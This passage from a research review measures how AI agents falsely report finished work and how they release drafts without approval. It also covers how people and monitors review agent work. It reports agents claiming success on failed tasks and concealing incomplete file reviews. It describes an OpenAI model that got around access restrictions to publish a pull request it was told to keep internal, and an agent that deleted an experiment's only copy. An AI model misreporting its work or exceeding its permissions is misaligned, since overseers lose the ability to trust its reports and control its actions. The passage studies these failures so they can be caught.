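*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents claim success on tasks they failed. The study uses 9,876 published runs of a customer-service test in which eight models handle requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. A program checks whether the database ends in the state the task requires, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. Of the 1,730 failed runs, Advani classed 36% as false successes because the agent's last message contained phrases such as "successfully" or "all set". Another 44% were honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the customer to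 a person. The rest were unclear. Hand labels for 200 of the messages agreed with the automatic labels in 91.5% of cases.

The agents completed most tasks, so the share of failures reported as successes overstates how often a customer would get a false report. In the airline and retail tasks, these false successes made up almost half of the failures but about 10% of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 12% of the claims in those tasks were false (601 of 5,139), which is high given that people treat such a claim as a reason not to check the work.

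GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it acts, did so in 79%. In its written reasoning, Qwen tended to argue that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had. In the telecom tasks, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. The simulated customer in those tasks could check the state of the system independently, which may have kept the agents' reports accurate. But telecom was the only group of tasks with this feature, and it had just 15 false successes, so something else about telecom may explain the difference.

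The labels combine a failed result with confident wording, so they don't distinguish an agent that never issued a refund from one that refunded the wrong amount and had no sign of the mistake.

Advani found a higher rate of false success, 76%, among 1,879 failed runs of AppWorld, a test with personal apps for things like email, payments and music. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database, so the label doesn't depend on wording. In typical false successes, the agent had looked up a lot of data, changed nothing and then recorded success. However, the models were older ones such as GPT-4o, and the count leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded nothing. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) also found that many false reports of success came from agents that were not close to succeeding. Among agents that have to move around and handle objects, 65% to 88% of false reports came when the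 agent had made no measurable progress.

An agent can also do part of a job and misreport how much it did. The agents in the file-review experiment mentioned earlier could have finished, since all the files fitted into each model's context and one distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*). When they left files unopened, they explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of cases, didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. Claude Opus 5 claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the rest. Grok 4.6, from xAI, mostly didn't mention the gap.

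The agents that admitted a gap missed 77% of the planted defects, compared with 58% for those that falsely claimed a complete review. An honest report was therefore no sign of better work, but it was useful because the user learned that the review was unfinished. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so their rates don't carry over to everyday work.

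A better figure for everyday work comes from real conversations between developers and coding agents. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew 500 sessions at random and compared 435 work reports with the logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. These claims include miscounted files and wrong technical explanations, so the share of reports that wrongly present work as finished must be lower. They also examined 339 claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them, and found that 69% overstated what the work achieved.

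In one such case, a user wanted an agent to deliver changes to a pull request (a proposed change to a project that others can review and merge). The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong repository. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts. In another case, an agent raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested only 100 results, so nothing changed. Sorting out a disputed claim typically took three more messages from the user and about six minutes of the agent's working time.

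### Why do agents report too early?

One cause is that an agent starts each new session with no memory of earlier ones. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes attempts to have Claude Opus 4.5 build a copy of the company's chat website over many sessions. Late in such a project, the agent in a new session would see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the job done. A half-built website doesn't show which parts are missing. Anthropic therefore had the agent in the first session list more than 200 features, such as opening a new chat and getting a reply, and mark them all as failing. In later sessions, the agent could compare the website with the list. This is an account of engineering practice, not a controlled experiment, but the mechanism is easy to follow and the list addresses it directly.

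Another cause seems to have been specific to one model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit, which engineers at Anthropic call "context anxiety". The company's *Scaling Managed Agents* adds that the behaviour was gone with Opus 4.5 in the same set-up, which is good evidence that the limit itself doesn't force agents to stop early.

Some agents stop even though they could continue. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, calls this "agentic laziness" and describes excuses such as "It's getting late, let's pick back up again tomorrow?" The suggested remedy is to ask the agent, in a loop, whether it is really done each time it claims to be. According to Mishra-Sharma, the agent then says that the work falls short and continues. This suggests that missing information doesn't cause every false report, since the question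 adds none. The evidence is weak, though, because a model may also call finished work unfinished when someone expresses doubt.

An agent can also base a false report on real evidence, especially if it wrote the tests itself. BOBA's silent misses are the clearest example, and Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in real sessions. In 56 of the 339 disputed claims, the agent had treated a genuine intermediate result as proof of more than it showed. One agent tested a rebuilt plug-in with a stand-in for its host program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent reported that the plug-in should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", although the health check had examined the previous version. While writing a cosmology program, Mishra-Sharma's agent tested it for a time with only one set of values.

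The evidence for this cause is strong in programming. It probably applies wherever agents choose their own checks.

Agents also tend to judge their own work generously. An engineer at Anthropic asked an agent to build a program for making video games. The program looked right at first, but the game's characters didn't respond to the controls, and nothing on the screen indicated why. The engineer reports that agents confidently praise their own mediocre work, particularly in design, where tests can't show that the praise is wrong. Having a second agent evaluate the work helped, but only after several rounds of tuning. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work anyway.

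Advani's measurements support the point about evaluators. Five models judged whether agents had completed their tasks. Checking the 10% of runs that the best judge found most suspicious would have caught 13% of the false successes, barely more than a random selection would have. A simple program based on word frequencies would have caught 72%, though half of its alarms would have been false. The judges treated confident closing words as a sign of completion regardless of the outcome, and giving them the full task specification didn't help.

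The most far-reaching explanation is that training rewards apparent completion, and Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. If the graders who score a model's work during training can't see what it did, they may reward a convincing summary and mark down one that admits a gap. Alternatively, the graders may be accurate, but the training tasks may be so easy that the model always does what it reports. A model that has learned to finish tasks would then get the same reward as one that has learned to claim it has finished them. The difference would appear only later, when a task is so tedious that claiming to have finished it takes much less effort than doing it.

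The evidence for this is indirect. OpenAI attributes false claims by o3, one of its earlier models, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. This account is valuable because few outsiders can see how a company trains its models, but it concerns only one model. OpenAI also says that it reduced the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Yet the three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after this change, and they failed to disclose the gap in 94% of their incomplete reviews. The remedy may have been too narrow, or training may not be the main cause. Smyth and colleagues didn't attempt a direct test, which would train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the grader can see the log, and then compare their reports.

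In May 2026, a commentator told VentureBeat that two of the largest AI companies had released the same command within days of each other but disagreed about who may declare an agent's work done. In Anthropic's version, for the coding agent Claude Code, a separate model decides. This may well reduce false reports, but it doesn't make the result a deliverable, because only a person with the authority to accept the work can do that.

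### The agent releases what it should only prepare

An agent may also finish the work properly but then send or publish it despite the user's restrictions on where it may go. This can happen when the agent has the necessary access and reads other instructions during the task, perhaps in a project's files, that describe sending or publishing as the normal last step.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. OpenAI tested an internal model built for very long tasks on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model developed a new schedule for lowering the learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each training step), which significantly improved the result. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions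 and submitted them as a pull request on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Anyone could read the method as soon as the pull request appeared.

Following the contest's rules over the instruction to use only Slack resembles an ordinary error, in which an agent takes those rules as the definition of a finished job. But the model did more than make that error, because it also got around technical restrictions on outside access. Earlier models gave up on the pull request when they couldn't get past those restrictions. The restrictions therefore seem to have kept their results private, rather than a better understanding of the Slack instruction.

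The agent released this draft on its own, without any person's approval, and OpenAI quickly closed the pull request. The reason the model followed the contest's instructions is less clear. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long tasks, and that training improved this, but it doesn't say whether the model had lost track of the instruction here. The whole account comes from OpenAI, which has published only a short description of the run.

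A pull request is formally a proposal, and for the contest's organisers it remains a draft until they accept it. From OpenAI's side, however, it was a release, because others could now rely on it. An agent told not to publish anything might therefore open a pull request and, by the contest's terms, have published nothing. The supplier memo reaches the committee in much the same way. Saving a file ordinarily just stores it, but saving it in the committee's folder also lets others use it.

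### Another agent or program uses the draft

A program that collects material for the next stage usually chooses it by location, name or date. It may take every file in a folder, or only the newest one. None of these properties shows whether anyone has approved the file. The agenda agent then copies the memo's conclusion into a new document, where it looks like any other agenda item. If the manager later rejects the memo, the agenda doesn't change.

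The NanoGPT pull request shows how fast this can happen. Several participants in the contest had seen it before OpenAI closed it, and six later record-setting submissions cite it. The first of these took 3,030 training steps and the last took 2,890. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the contest. Opus found the pull request, adopted its method and credited it.

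This real case resembles the flawless memo that nobody approved. The method worked, so nobody could object to its quality, but OpenAI lost the choice of whether and when to publish it. People and an agent both spread the method, and they had little reason to hesitate because the pull request looked like any other submission. The credit made the reuse easy to trace, but readers couldn't tell from it that OpenAI hadn't approved the release.

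The same thing happens on a smaller scale within a project when an agent's report becomes a record for later sessions. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent added four to-do files to six existing ones and reported that the number of open tasks had risen from 6 to 14. The project's status file needed the same correction, and a later session that trusted it would have started from a wrong count. The user prevented this by asking how six had become fourteen.

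Handing parts of a task to other agents can have a similar effect. In 1,200 further reviews, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade six models to use subagents (agents that the main agent starts to do part of its work). Models that had to use subagents were more likely to open every file. But when their review was incomplete, the final report didn't disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was higher with subagents than without. The main agent may have dropped warnings from its subagents, or the subagents may never have given any, and the figures don't show which. Anthropic acknowledges, as Smyth and colleagues note, that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to the user without verifying them.

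Some systems automatically start the next stage when the agent reports that it has finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) concludes that a program shouldn't rely on such reports alone if it can check the state of the work itself. In one of its set-ups, a program let the task continue only when the agent had written the expected status marker. Missing markers stopped 22.7% of runs before the work was finished, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. Depending on the design, a system that waits for the agent's report may stall more often than it passes on unfinished work.

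### A person passes the draft on unread

Suppose the manager receives the memo, reads the first line and forwards it to the committee's secretary with the words "please find attached". Because the memo comes from the manager, the secretary assumes that she has checked it and adds it to the agenda. But the secretary can't tell from the message whether the manager meant to approve the memo or only wanted comments.

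If the manager meant to approve the memo but hadn't read it, it seems better to treat it as approved, hold her responsible for it, and conclude that she reviewed it badly. One could object that nobody can accept what they haven't read. But reading leaves no visible trace, so if approval depended on it, the committee could never know whether it was allowed to rely on a memo. A rule that stops the release is the right response to a missing approval, but approval without reading calls for a better review, which a signature can't guarantee.

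Faulty work can get through two organisations in a row, as happened with a report that the consulting firm Deloitte delivered to the Australian government. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* says that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned Deloitte in December 2024 to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025, and the department published it on its website that month.

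On 22 August, the Australian Financial Review reported that academics suspected Deloitte of using AI. The Department of Finance then wrote to the firm about the footnotes in Deloitte's report, and on 27 August the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations forwarded further questions from the journalist about court cases the report cited. Fortune (2025) reported that the errors included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, said he had alerted the media that the report was "full of fabricated references".

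Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect. The corrected version discloses the use of Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that offers OpenAI's models. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund and, on 14 October, apologised in a letter to the department's secretary (Deloitte, 2025).

Like the memo whose errors the manager missed, the report was a faulty deliverable rather than an unapproved draft. It contained invented facts, but people at Deloitte let it through as final, and people at the department then published it. There is no sign that an agent sent it on its own.

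Someone may have passed the document on unread, or read all 237 pages without looking up the footnotes. Reading alone does little to catch an invented reference, which looks like a real one until somebody searches for it. Each acceptance probably also made the next one easier. The department had paid a large firm for an independent assurance review, and the public found the result on a government website, so at each stage people had some reason to think others had checked the details.

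The report still needed corrections after another round of approval. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a corrected version on 3 October 2025 and replaced it on 3 February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

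## How often do users meet these failures, and do they notice them?

The false references in Deloitte's report became public after a researcher in the same field alerted the press. Most delegated work is never read by such an expert, and nobody can directly count unnoticed errors. The available evidence is indirect and covers what users complain about, what they remember when prompted, and how they review agents' work.

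### What users report on Reddit

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities. They drew up a first list of failure categories from 120 posts and added six more after a language model searched larger samples for missing ones. The final list, called MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups. A language model then applied it to all the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them. When the researchers compared its labels with their own for 95 posts, about 95% of the failures it reported were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures they had found.

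The most common complaint, at 15.4% of the failures, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Ignored instructions made up 13.0%. No category exactly matches unchecked assumptions, changing sources or unapproved drafts, but some are similar.

| Failure | Closest categories in MANDATE | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked assumption | Claims with more certainty than the evidence supports | 3.6% |
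| | Plans that diverge from the task | 1.8% |
| Source drift | References that don't match what they point to | 0.8% |
| | Plans that the agent doesn't revise when circumstances change | 0.5% |
| Unapproved draft | False accounts of what the agent did | 10.3% |
| | Stopping before the task is done | 4.5% |
| | Consequential actions without asking | 4.2% |

The list covers unapproved drafts best, especially the false completion reports that lead people to rely on them. In one paraphrased post, an agent reported that a set of changes was complete, but the user later found that it had not updated one of the 15 files.

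Unchecked assumptions are harder to find in the list. The definition of unwarranted certainty includes failing to flag assumptions. But a user who gets a wrong number may complain only that the agent is bad at the task, and the list leaves out complaints about ability.

The categories cover source drift worst. The two closest to it contain only 87 of the 6,623 failures, or 1.3%. Neither fits the supplier memo well, because the 10.00 matches the export and the agent revised its plan when the database timed out.

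### Why the shares are not rates

The 10.3% is the share of reported failures that were false accounts of the agent's actions. The share of all tasks that agents misreport is unknown, because nobody knows how many tasks these users delegated. The reports may also be unrepresentative, because people tend to post about unusual or annoying things and most of the communities are about coding or running models.

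Trends in the shares can also mislead. The share of failures in which agents departed from instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months. Agents may have become better at following instructions, but the share would also fall if users complained more about other kinds of failure.

To see whether the Reddit reports reflect users' experience, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent users of agents in July and August 2026. About 45% worked in software engineering. Each participant first described a failure from memory. Only 36 described a specific case that counted as a delegation failure, and these cases covered 14 of the 23 categories. Participants then read a definition and a short scenario for each of five categories and said whether they had experienced that failure. With these prompts, each of the 23 categories was familiar to at least one participant. Of the 16 participants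 asked about agents that flatter users or apologise too much, 13 had encountered one, although nobody had mentioned this failure from memory.

Mittal and colleagues compared the lists using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between the Reddit shares and the shares of participants who had experienced each failure was 0.03, so a category's rank in the Reddit data gives almost no indication of how many participants had experienced that failure. The correlation between the shares who recalled each failure unprompted and the shares who had experienced it was −0.06.

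The survey is also imprecise, because only 14 to 17 people rated each category. Of 17 people, 13 had encountered unwarranted certainty, but with so few people, the share among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 93%. This uncertainty alone would weaken a correlation with the Reddit data. The survey also asked whether people had ever experienced a failure, so a daily failure counts the same as one that happened once.

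### Are severe failures harder to notice?

Participants rated how severe each failure was and how easy it would be to notice, on scales from 1 to 5. They tended to rate the more severe categories as harder to notice (the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). Taking consequential actions without permission and giving false accounts of what the agent did both scored high on severity and low on ease of noticing. Stopping early was rated among the least severe, at 2.35, perhaps because users can often see that work is missing and tell the agent to continue.

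These ratings are opinions and don't test whether people notice the failures. Of the 365 ratings, 178 came from people who said they had not experienced the failure. Those who said they had experienced it considered it less severe and easier to notice. Mittal and colleagues relate the difference in severity to a known tendency to give more weight to risks people read about than to risks they have lived through. But the second group also leaves out people who encountered the failure without noticing it, because a participant who received ten memos with outdated prices and spotted none would answer that this had never happened.

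The same problem affects the finding that people had more often experienced the failures that are easy to notice (a correlation of 0.46). Those failures may be more common, or people may have missed more of the others.

Mittal and colleagues found that failures familiar to more participants tended to have less developed research (a correlation of −0.46). This is partly reasonable, because leaks of private data can do a lot of harm even though only one of the 14 participants had experienced one. They also found 214 surveys, test sets, workshops and other signs of organised research on the 23 categories, but only 20 dealt with agents that do delegated work.

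### How often do people review agents' work?

Pull requests are useful for studying this because their review leaves a public record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents submitted to popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% were reviewed only by other agents, and 15.9% had at least one human reviewer.

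The last figure doesn't necessarily mean that people review agents' work less than each other's. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those by humans. The overall figure is lower mainly because it includes many projects where agents' work receives little recorded review from anyone. A change also counts as unreviewed if a person reads it carefully and approves it without commenting.

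People's role in these reviews differed more. Of the reviewed pull requests in the comparison, people alone reviewed 25.2% of those written by humans and 8.1% of those written by agents. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were commands to an agent, such as to fix something, compared with 1.6% on human work. A person may give such a command after a careful reading or just in response to an automatic error message. The remaining comments range from detailed criticism to "thanks", so the counts don't measure how thorough the reviews were.

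*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. They may have been more suspicious of it, or it may have needed more correction.

Outside formal review, people often check only whether something works at all. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), running the code came up in 52.8% of the accounts of how scientists check AI-written code, and reading it came up in 19.4%. A set of tests came up in only 2.8%, and a colleague's review in 2.0%. Running a program catches crashes, but the weather program that divided by 121 instead of 240 ran without crashing.

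Lack of time explains part of this. One engineer quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) reported that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Gəruslu (2026) argues that AI speeds up writing while the capacity to review stays limited, so the time saved on writing may go into checking. This is an opinion column based on eight sources, seven of them posts by practitioners, and it makes no claim about how common the problem is. Gəruslu recommends setting aside fixed time for review and asking for small pieces of work that are easy to check, such as a test for one payment function rather than a complete online shop.

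### Approving requests without reading them

Reviewing an agent's finished work doesn't cover everything it does along the way. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers separately how they review code and how they approve agents' actions, such as running a command or reading a file. They found that 64% of the developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

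Developers who reviewed code closely were hardly more careful about approving actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps they expect to find any problem when they read the code. But an action can do harm that doesn't show up in the code, just as checking the prices in the supplier memo wouldn't reveal that the agent had saved the memo in the committee's folder.

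Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though this doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more requests without close review, so the agents that do the most may get the least scrutiny.

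All these answers are self-reported, and people may be reluctant to admit that they don't read what they approve. Records of approvals avoid that problem, but a high approval rate, such as the 97% in Claude Code mentioned earlier, doesn't show that users approve blindly. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a careful user will approve 97 too. To tell whether users are careful, one would need to know how many of the other three requests they refuse.

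Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may be watching the whole run instead of judging each request, which could work well for visible mistakes but poorly for an action that finishes in a second.

### Why careful people miss rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to overlook a problem or follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. A Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia describes how such habits can develop at work. If a system is reliable for months, an employee learns that checking rarely changes the result, but still has to step in and take responsibility when the system fails.

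This matters even as agents improve. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent makes an error in 10 of 100 memos and the manager catches 8 of them, so 2 wrong memos reach the committee. A better agent makes an error in only 2 of 100. After weeks of finding almost nothing, the manager now catches only a quarter of the errors, so an average of 1.5 wrong memos reach the committee. An 80% drop in the agent's errors has reduced the number of wrong memos the committee receives by only 25%.

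The manager has a reason to check less as the agent improves. If each check takes 10 minutes, she spends 1,000 minutes finding 8 errors with the original agent, or 125 minutes per error. With the better agent, she would spend 625 minutes per error even if she still caught 80% of them. Checking less may be reasonable for memos where a mistake does little harm, but it is a bad choice if one wrong memo could lose the firm a large contract.

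Fluent text makes errors harder to find because a wrong statement reads much like a correct one. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code. Someone who proofreads the supplier memo will find nothing wrong unless they also open B's quote and check when A's price was current.

In an experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, summarised by the blog Tech Trenches, researchers chose a task just beyond the ability of GPT-4, then a leading model. Consultants without AI got the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60.0% for those who also had guidance on writing prompts. Access to GPT-4 made consultants worse at a task that most could evidently solve without it. Newer models would probably solve that task, but people still have to recognise which tasks a newer model can't solve.

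Sometimes reviewers don't know enough to check the work at all, and reading more carefully would help them little. In a Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University survey of 319 knowledge workers, which Tech Trenches also describes, 58 reported barriers to inspecting AI responses, such as not knowing the subject well enough.

### Poor AI work passed on to colleagues

If the person who delegated the work doesn't catch a problem, a colleague may have to. Researchers at BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab use the term "workslop" for AI-generated material that looks like good work but doesn't advance the task. According to Tech Trenches, they surveyed 1,150 US desk workers in 2025, and 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Recipients estimated that they spent nearly two hours dealing with each case.

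In a later survey, about 53% of 962 desk workers admitted sending AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. BetterUp, which sells coaching, paid for the data collection, and the paper is not yet peer-reviewed. The software company Glean surveyed 6,000 workers and found that 41% sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain. Both companies may benefit from the impression that firms need help with AI, so independent surveys would be valuable.

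Even accurate figures of this kind would not measure unapproved drafts, because the senders may have read the work and approved it despite its weaknesses. Tech Trenches found no measurement of how much AI-generated work people pass on unread. Recipients can also only report work they recognise as poor, so they would not count the supplier memo, which is short, clear and apparently useful.

Employers can contribute to the problem. People were more likely to admit sending such work if their organisation encouraged AI use. A manager who rewards employees for using AI, or for speed, gives them little reason to spend an hour checking a memo that already looks finished.

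Tech Trenches also cites figures from LinearB, a software company that sells tools for analysing engineering work. They suggest that recipients of agents' code put off reviewing it. A quarter of agent-written pull requests waited at least 17.6 hours before anyone picked them up, while the equivalent figure for work written without AI was 3.4 hours. Only 32.7% of AI pull requests were merged within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of manual ones. The figures don't show whether reviewers stopped the rest because the work was weak or never got round to reviewing it.

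### Human attention at OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies that build agents also depend on people to guide the agents' work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Over the previous six months, more than half of its successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

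An intervention could be anything from correcting a serious mistake to answering a simple question. The figure also excludes failed tasks and doesn't measure how often people missed problems that called for intervention. Still, many of the agent's successes came partly from a person paying attention.

In Anthropic's study of its own workforce, as reported by Inc. Russia, waiting for a human response accounted for 80% of the time in Claude sessions. That figure may include time when nobody was reviewing the agent's work. For example, an agent that works for 12 minutes and then waits 48 minutes for someone to return from a meeting also waits 80% of the time. The share of interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, so supervising them has become a sizeable task.

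Earlier figures suggest that each session needs less help than before. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the average number of human interventions in employees' Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so employees probably hadn't just stopped paying attention. A fall in interventions alone wouldn't be reassuring, because people also intervene less when they stop checking.

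### When does human review work?

People find problems in agents' work, and their comments often lead to changes. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, developers adopted 56.5% of the code changes that human reviewers suggested, compared with 16.6% of those suggested by AI reviewers. These rates don't measure what share of the errors the human reviewers found.

In the small experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, described earlier, participants correctly judged about three quarters of an agent's results, but judging them was their only task. A manager who reads a memo between meetings has a harder job, particularly if the last twenty memos were fine.

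Making checks easier seems to help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with checking AI output when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious. Wu and colleagues similarly found that developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines changed, less often approved four sensitive types of action without close review. Diffs may help by giving people something concrete to check, though careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review sensitive actions closely.

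One participant in Mittal and colleagues' survey now always reviews the diff instead of trusting the agent's summary, a habit adopted after an agent exceeded its task. Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common longer-term remedy was changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the remedies they described. After false reports, they turned more to checking the work themselves.

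Disclosure may also lead to closer review. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that open-source projects with policies on AI contributions have had more disclosure of AI use and more extensive discussion during review. Projects that adopt such policies may already take review more seriously, so the policies may not be the cause.

For documents, the most useful step is probably to have the reviewer open the sources. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes this procedure for reports on the impact of research. Reviewers go through most of an agent's findings one by one and open the source of each before accepting, editing or rejecting the finding. They can also add findings that the agent missed. In the supplier memo, a reviewer who opened the sources would find the VAT error if B's quote mentions the tax. The reviewer would find the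 outdated price only by also asking whether the export is the right source.

A reviewer also needs enough time and the authority to stop the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites the payments company Stripe, whose agents reportedly produce more than 1,300 pull requests a week, all subject to human review. This number alone doesn't show how closely anyone reads them or whether a reviewer has ever changed the outcome.

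*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests testing reviewers by planting known errors in agents' work. Suppose a firm plants 20 errors in a month's memos and its reviewers catch 12, or 60%. If they also find 6 real errors, the memos probably contained about 10 real errors (6 / 0.60), of which 4 got through. The firm must remove the planted errors before anyone relies on the memos. The estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find, so the firm would have to plant errors like a gross price labelled as net or a figure from an old export, rather than misspelled names.

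## What would a monitor have to record and compare?

Planting errors shows how much reviewers miss, but not which of the real memos are wrong. Finding those requires a monitor, which is a program, model or person that watches the steps of a task and raises an alarm. The simplest monitor would look only at the finished work. This would work badly for the supplier memo, because its recommendation depends on which of the two errors somebody has corrected.

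| Errors corrected | Price of A | Price of B | Recommendation | Gap | Is the recommendation right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.00 | 11.20 | A | 1.20 | Yes, by luck |
| Only the VAT error | 10.00 | 9.33 | B | 0.67 | No |
| Only A's old price | 9.20 | 11.20 | A | 2.00 | Yes, but the gap is far too large |
| Both | 9.20 | 9.33 | A | 0.13 | Yes |

Suppose a monitor had the right answer, supplier A, and checked only whether each version recommended it. It would accept three of the four versions, including the original with both errors, and reject the one in which a colleague had fixed only the VAT error. A firm that judged its checks by whether they led to the right recommendation might conclude that checking for VAT does harm.

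The gap between the prices is more informative, since 1.20 and 2.00 are both far from 0.13. But nobody knows the right gap in advance, which is why the manager asked for the memo. A monitor can instead compare what the agent relied on with what it should have relied on, if it has records of both.

### How often a right result hides a wrong step

In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs. In 254 of those successful runs (28%), they broke at least one procedural rule. Most often they lacked a permission they needed (164 runs), and in 126 runs they took an action or sent a message without the evidence for it. The share of successful runs with a broken rule rose from 11% in the easiest setting to 45% in the hardest, so a good result is weaker evidence that the agent followed procedure when the case is hard.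 Claude Opus 5 reached every required outcome most often but broke a rule in 36% of its successful runs, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such runs "corrupt success", even if the agent did nothing dishonest. Some rule violations also hardly matter. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines customer-service runs with a perfect score and finds agents that skipped a required calculator and added 248 and 259 themselves, correctly getting 507. Far more often, an agent broke the rules by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which need not affect the outcome. If a monitor raised an alarm for every violation, the important ones would be hard to spot.

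A monitor also has to check results. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test on medical records, scores the investigation separately from the verdict because an agent can investigate soundly and still misread one finding at the end.

Checking the end of a run often doesn't reveal the error, even when the task has failed. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, human annotators labelled each step of more than 2,000 coding and computer-use runs, and the last step looked correct in 84% of the failed runs. One run counted as solved even though the agent, after running out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room.

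### Four records and what to compare

| Record | Example entry for the memo | What raises an alarm | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of assumptions | "B's 11.20 is net of VAT. Basis: none. Used in: price comparison. Status: unchecked." | The conclusion depends on an unchecked entry | Mostly advice |
| Source log | "Wanted: price database. Used: file prices_A, read today at 9:14, data from last quarter, fingerprint 7c1e." | The agent used another source, the content has changed, or the data is too old | Tests of a related ledger; only advice on fingerprints and age limits |
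| Links from claims to passages | "'B costs 11.20 net': B's quote, page 1, line 'Total'." | The passage doesn't support the claim | Several tests |
| Log of status changes and outgoing actions | "Memo, version 1. Status: draft. Saved in committee folder at 11:02. Approved by: nobody." | Work leaves without approval | Tests of the failure, not of the remedy |

**Assumptions.** *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for calculations in theoretical physics that, before deriving anything, must write down how it interprets the problem: the definitions, the conventions and the range in which the result should hold. Any later step that depends on one of these choices refers to the record of it, so a researcher can trace what would change if the choice were wrong.

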